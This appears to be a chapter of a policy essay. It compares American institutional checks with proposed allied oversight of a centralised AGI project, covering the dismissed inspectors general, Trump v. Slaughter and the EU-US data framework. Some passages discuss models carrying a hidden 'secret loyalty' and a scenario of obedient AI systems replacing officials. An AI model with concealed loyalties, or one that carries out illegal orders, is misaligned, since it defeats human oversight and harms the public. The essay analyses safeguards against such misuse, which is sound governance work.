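A president who can withstand a chip embargo still has to contend with Congress, judges, state governors and his own officials. How much allied oversight would add depends on what they can already do. The table uses five measures to compare them with allied overseers who have the rights MacAskill's plan would give them. The entries are rough judgements.

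| Check | Power to stop an act | Access to information | Speed | Independence from the president | Independence from the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Very wide | Subpoenas, if the majority wants them | Months | High only under his opponents | Medium, because companies lobby |
| Courts | Wide, once someone sues | What the parties present | Days to years | High | High |
| Inspectors general | None | Very good inside agencies | Weeks to months | Low since 2025 | High |
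| States | Over companies only | Company reports | Days to sue, years to legislate | High | Medium |
| Armed forces | Refusal of illegal orders | Good on their own operations | Immediate | Low at the top | High |
| Company employees | None, but they can refuse or leak | Very good inside the company | Immediate | High | Low |
| Rival developers | None, but they can refuse to supply | Good technical judgement, little access | Days | Low if they want contracts | High towards one another |
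| Allied overseers | Over listed decisions, if Washington complies | Whatever the agreement grants | Weeks | High for leaders, lower for dependent countries | Fairly high |

Staff and inspectors see most of what happens in an AI project but cannot order it to stop. Judges can, but they know only what others present to them. American checks therefore rely on one another. For example, an engineer notices a problem, a reporter or legislator publicises it, and someone it has harmed goes to court.

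### Watchdogs a president can dismiss

Inspectors general investigate fraud and abuse from inside federal agencies. Congress created them after the Watergate scandal. In a centralised AI project, an inspector general could read the logs, question staff and report abuses to Congress, such as officials using an unreleased model to plan prosecutions of the president's critics.

On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general. Eight of them sued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* describes a two-sentence dismissal email citing "changing priorities". Their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. The law required Trump to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. According to The Washington Times (2025), Congress had adopted that rule in 2022 because of dismissals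 he made in 2020.

Eight months after the email, Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had broken the law by firing the eight inspectors general, but she did not reinstate them. He could have removed them again by giving 30 days' notice, and she held that losing 30 days of work "is not irreparable harm", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). By then he had nominated successors to four of them. The case resumed in July 2026, and the inspectors can realistically hope for back pay at most.

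The president could not fire an allied inspector, because the inspector's own government employs him. But cancelling his building pass would shut him out as effectively as it did his American counterparts.

The Supreme Court then removed a stronger protection. On 29 June 2026, it ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, without giving a reason. Dozens of other boards have similar protections. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that these protections probably no longer hold for boards that wield executive power, for example by issuing binding rules.

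The same day, the Court ruled in favour of a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes this as a narrow ruling that the administration had not let the governor answer the accusations against her. The Court also found that the bank's "distinct historical tradition" justified protecting its governors, but a new AI regulator would have no such tradition.

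*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposed that Congress give a board of technical experts binding authority over a government project, including over the training of new models. This is one of the main American alternatives to an allied veto, but *Slaughter*, decided nine months after she wrote, weakens it because a president could now probably dismiss any expert who voted no.

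Congress could still prevent the president from benefiting by dismissing the experts. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can require a quorum, or a supermajority that needs votes from the minority party's members. If the project could not train a new model without the board's approval, and the board could not act without a quorum, a president who emptied the board would halt his own project until the Senate confirmed replacements. He would have good reason to veto such a law, so Congress would do best to include the rule in the act that first funds the project.

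*Slaughter* may also cast doubt on an allied veto. The Court reasoned that all executive power belongs to the president, and that anyone who wields it must answer to him through the threat of dismissal. A foreign official with a binding vote on an American government project would not answer to him. The United States has long shared decisions with allies in bodies such as NATO, so the objection might well fail. But a president who wanted to ignore the veto would have a respectable argument to take to court.

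### What judges could and could not undo

Courts have had more success in preventing dismissals than in reversing them. Early in 2025 the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence put officers who had worked on diversity programmes on leave and prepared to dismiss them. The officers sued, and a judge froze the dismissals in March. An appeals court upheld his order in July 2026. Law & Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents* reports that the agencies must follow their own rules on reassignment and appeal, even when the instruction to dismiss comes from the top. The officers had no right to stay permanently, but they were still on paid leave when they sued, whereas the inspectors general had already lost their posts.

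Companies have had mixed results in court. In Anthropic's case, the courts struck down only one of the Pentagon's two supply-chain designations. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, calls the Pentagon's action an apparent attempt to punish the company and intimidate others, and notes that American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran at the time. A company that refuses a president can therefore expect some help from the courts, but it may still be punished.

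Judges have also limited the use of troops at home. In December 2025 the Supreme Court declined to let Trump deploy the National Guard in Illinois while the state's lawsuit continued. About a week later he announced he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

In all these disputes, someone knew what the government had done and could show a judge how it had hurt them. Courts could therefore stop an openly partisan prosecution or an unlawful order to a company. But they can do nothing about a secret loyalty until somebody finds it. The same would be true if a president were quietly taking political advice from a model that nobody else could use.

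### Congress, the states and the armed forces

Congress could do the most to stop a president from building an AI workforce loyal to himself. Building one would take years of budgets and contracts, and Congress can refuse the money, demand to see the rules the models follow, and ultimately remove him from office. But a new law needs his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and committees run by his own party have little desire to investigate him.

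The states are better placed to restrain a company head. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect employees who warn of dangers. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. British testers have no legal right to similar information. However, the developers write the summaries themselves, and the Act defines catastrophic risk by deaths and property damage, so a model's secret loyalty might not count until it had caused such harm. Laws that require outside audits go further if the auditors look for secret loyalties.

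No state can regulate a project that the federal government runs itself. The states' strength against a president is that they run elections and have their own police. They can also sue, as Illinois did.

American officers swear an oath to the Constitution and must refuse clearly illegal orders. They could stop a violent seizure of power that needed soldiers, but they might never learn that a company had built a hidden loyalty into the systems it sold them. The president also chooses their commanders. In February 2025 Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer. At the same time, the defence secretary moved to replace the services' top lawyers, who advise commanders on whether orders are legal.

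### Staff, rivals and outside evaluators

If a company head plants a secret loyalty, the company's own engineers are the most likely to notice. Hastings-Woodhouse wants staff on a government project to have a formal channel for dissent. A representative would argue their case so they could stay anonymous, and the law would protect them from reprisals.

For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that carries urgent intelligence warnings to the top of the American government. In its first year, it cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. No group of allied cabinets could match that speed. But the system would send a warning about the president to the president, so it would also have to send copies automatically to both parties' leaders in Congress, and it could send them to allied overseers too.

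Government inspectors rely heavily on AI companies for their knowledge. Segal notes that American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while federal spending on AI research outside defence was about $3.3 billion in the 2025 financial year. One reason to keep several rival developers is that they have the expertise officials lack. But a rival needs the owner's permission to look inside a model, and a company head with something to hide would refuse.

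The four outside evaluators that OpenAI agreed to admit in November 2026 could see more of its work than most government inspectors do. They may catch a dishonest executive, but their access depends on an agreement with the company, and they have no authority to stop its work. The audits and board reviews that companies promised after signing the White House accord of September 2026 are also voluntary. None of these arrangements lets anyone examine what a president does with a model after the government has bought it.

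### When a leader no longer needs people

Many American checks work because a president needs other people to carry out his orders. In a scenario from Forethought, a popular president announces that AI systems will work throughout the executive branch, put his instructions first and check only minimally whether they are legal. Some officials resign in protest, and the press objects. He still replaces staff with the loyal systems and pressures the courts until they allow it. The resignations don't hinder him because he wanted to fill those posts with AI, and a strike would have as little effect.

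Suppose an illegal operation needs 50 people, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing or telling a reporter. The chance that nobody does is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the operation needs only five people, the chance rises to 77 per cent.

Automation would most weaken the checks that rely on people inside the government or a company, such as soldiers, civil servants and engineers. Judges and legislators would keep their formal powers but might have nobody to enforce their decisions. The marshals who carry out federal court orders work for the Justice Department, so the president could replace them too. State governments would remain a check for longer because they employ their own staff.

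An American president cannot use AI to replace a Japanese minister or the guards at a data centre in Canada, so allied governments are less vulnerable to this than any institution in Washington. But AGI would reduce their leverage by replacing foreign researchers and helping American factories copy foreign parts.

Allied leaders could also use AI to replace their own officials. When the heads of the Dutch intelligence agencies cut back what they shared with Washington in 2025, they could use their own judgement about how the Americans might use the intelligence. A prime minister whose intelligence service consisted of obedient AI could have overruled such doubts without anyone knowing. An American president would then need to persuade only the leader of each allied country.

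### European judges and American surveillance

A long dispute over personal data shows how foreign and American checks can work together. Since 1995 EU law has generally barred companies from sending personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately. The European Commission accepted American protections in 2000. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled that decision in 2015 after a challenge by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. In 2020 it annulled the replacement too. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) explains that American surveillance did not meet European privacy standards or give people a proper way to complain.

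Companies on both sides needed the data, so Washington changed its rules. In October 2022 President Biden issued an executive order that, according to Mondaq's *June Data Wrap*, allows intelligence agencies to access Europeans' data only when necessary and proportionate to protect national security. The order also led to the creation of a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. The Commission then approved a third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. The European judges had thus changed the rules American agencies followed, even though they could not give those agencies orders.

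The Europeans had to rely on Americans to check that US intelligence agencies kept to the limits on surveillance. The review court belongs to the Justice Department, and a president can rewrite the executive order behind it at any time, as Schrems's organisation noyb points out in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the American body that had reviewed the bank-data programme in 2020, was expected to check how the agencies carried out the order.

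In January 2025 Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten. The chair was already due to leave, so only one member remained, a Republican. The Record reports that without a quorum the board could no longer open or close projects, though its staff could continue work that the members had already approved. The agencies it oversees could continue their surveillance because they did not need the board's permission.

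A district court ruled in May 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful. That summer the D.C. Circuit (2025), the appeals court for Washington, suspended the ruling, and in October it put the case on hold until the Supreme Court had decided *Slaughter*. The appeals court heard the case in November 2026, almost 22 months after the dismissals, with the members still out of office. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports their lawyer's main argument, which was that Congress had signalled that it wanted an independent board by moving the board out of the president's executive office and deleting a crucial clause from its founding law.

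The European courts have so far left the framework in place. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul it, arguing that the review court was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court rejected his case in September 2025. According to the National Law Review, its judges seem to have considered American law only as it stood in July 2023, so they did not take into account the later damage to the privacy board.

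Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025. EUR-Lex's notice, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025), lists the United States among the parties, so the US government takes the European courts seriously enough to appear before them. Duball's *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* reports that the ruling was still pending on 19 November 2026. Schrems was preparing another challenge but had not yet filed it.

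*Slaughter* also created a problem because the FTC enforces the privacy promises that companies make under the framework. In its 2023 decision, the European Commission described the FTC as independent and said that presidents could dismiss its members only for specified reasons, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions For EU-US Data Transfers*. On 31 July 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which represents national regulators, asked the Commission to examine whether the framework was still valid. noyb counts 259 references to the FTC in the decision. It also quotes Schrems as saying that the United States no longer has any independent authorities, which is an overstatement because the Federal Reserve's governors kept their protection against dismissal.

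American and European officials defended the framework in November. At the conference Duball covered, Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said *Slaughter* mainly concerns the commercial side of the arrangement, not government access to data. She is right about the FTC, but the privacy board oversees government access, and the dispute over its members raises the same question about independence. More than 3,700 organisations use the framework, which also gives the Commission a strong reason to find it adequate.

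European judges had an advantage over allied ministers because they did not have to weigh a ruling against trade or defence. But they were slow. Schrems's two victories came five years apart, and Latombe's case has lasted more than three years. The judges also cannot inspect an American agency, so they rely mainly on American overseers to learn whether it follows the rules. The review court does not hear complaints from Americans about surveillance at home.

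A supply contract that lets allies suspend chip deliveries when usage logs stop could also protect American watchdogs. It might let allies suspend deliveries if the president dismissed the project's inspector general without notice, or if the post stayed vacant for 60 days. Allied governments would not have to judge the president's conduct, because everyone could see whether the post was empty.

### Whether foreign support discredits a president's critics

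Allied objections could backfire if a president used them to present his opponents at home as agents of foreign governments. American history offers some support for this worry. In 1793 the French envoy, Edmond-Charles Genêt, tried to bypass President Washington and appeal directly to the American public. This caused so much anger that even Thomas Jefferson, who sympathised with France, wanted him recalled. In 1798, during a naval conflict with France, President Adams's party accused Jefferson's followers of serving the French and passed the Sedition Act, which it used to prosecute newspaper editors who supported Jefferson.

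Foreign pressure has also helped a sitting leader more recently. In July 2025 Trump threatened Brazil with a 50 per cent tariff and demanded that it end former president Jair Bolsonaro's trial for plotting a coup. President Lula called Bolsonaro's supporters traitors, and his own poll ratings improved. The court convicted Bolsonaro in September. Lula was defending his country's courts, but a president attacking his own country's courts could exploit allied tariffs in the same way.

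Accusing opponents of serving a foreign power does not always work. Jefferson won the election of 1800 despite it. In Poland, the governing Law and Justice party spent years portraying the opposition leader, Donald Tusk, as a servant of Germany, while the EU withheld billions of euros over the party's treatment of the courts. Tusk's coalition still won a majority in 2023.

American officials had handled Brazil more carefully in 2022. They urged its generals and politicians, often in private, to respect the coming election, and Washington quickly recognised Lula's victory. The commanders of the army and air force refused to join Bolsonaro's plot. They might have refused without American encouragement, but private advice to respect the result gave Bolsonaro little he could use to discredit Lula.

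A president can also call his critics traitors when no foreigner is involved. In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress recorded a video reminding troops that they could refuse illegal orders. Trump accused them of seditious behaviour and said it was punishable by death. Excluding allies from oversight would not protect a president's critics from such attacks, though it would remove one piece of evidence he could cite.

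A few well-known cases cannot establish how often foreign support backfires, and the outcomes of these elections and trials all had other causes too. The cases do suggest that economic threats are riskier than defending a rule, such as respect for an election result. Private advice is less risky still, but it does not inform voters. An ally that found misuse of AGI could reduce the risk of backfiring by giving the same evidence to both parties in Congress. If Congress had approved the ally's role in advance, its members could also answer that the foreigners were carrying out a role given to them under American law.

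### What allies add to American checks

Allied warnings help most when American institutions still work, while an off-switch controlled by allies could help even after those institutions had failed. For a rough calculation, suppose that Americans would learn of 40 per cent of plots in time without help, that allied inspectors would raise this to 70 per cent, and that an off-switch would stop one in five of the plots that Americans failed to stop. The table shows the share of all plots that would fail.

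| Allied contribution | If Americans stop half the plots they learn of | If Americans stop a tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 4% |
| Warnings | 35% | 7% |
| Off-switch | 36% | 23% |

With these invented inputs, warnings add 15 percentage points when American institutions are fairly strong but only 3 when they are weak. The switch adds 16 points when institutions are fairly strong and 19 when they are weak. This pattern does not depend on the exact figures.

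Only the switch could substitute for American checks, and nobody has built one. For the next several years, allies could mainly offer testing, evidence and objections, which have an effect only if Americans act on them. This is less of a problem when the suspect is the head of a company than when it is the president. Allied inspectors may be the only official witnesses a president cannot fire, but he can still deny them access. Congress would therefore be wrong to leave its own inspectors' posts vacant because allied inspectors were watching.
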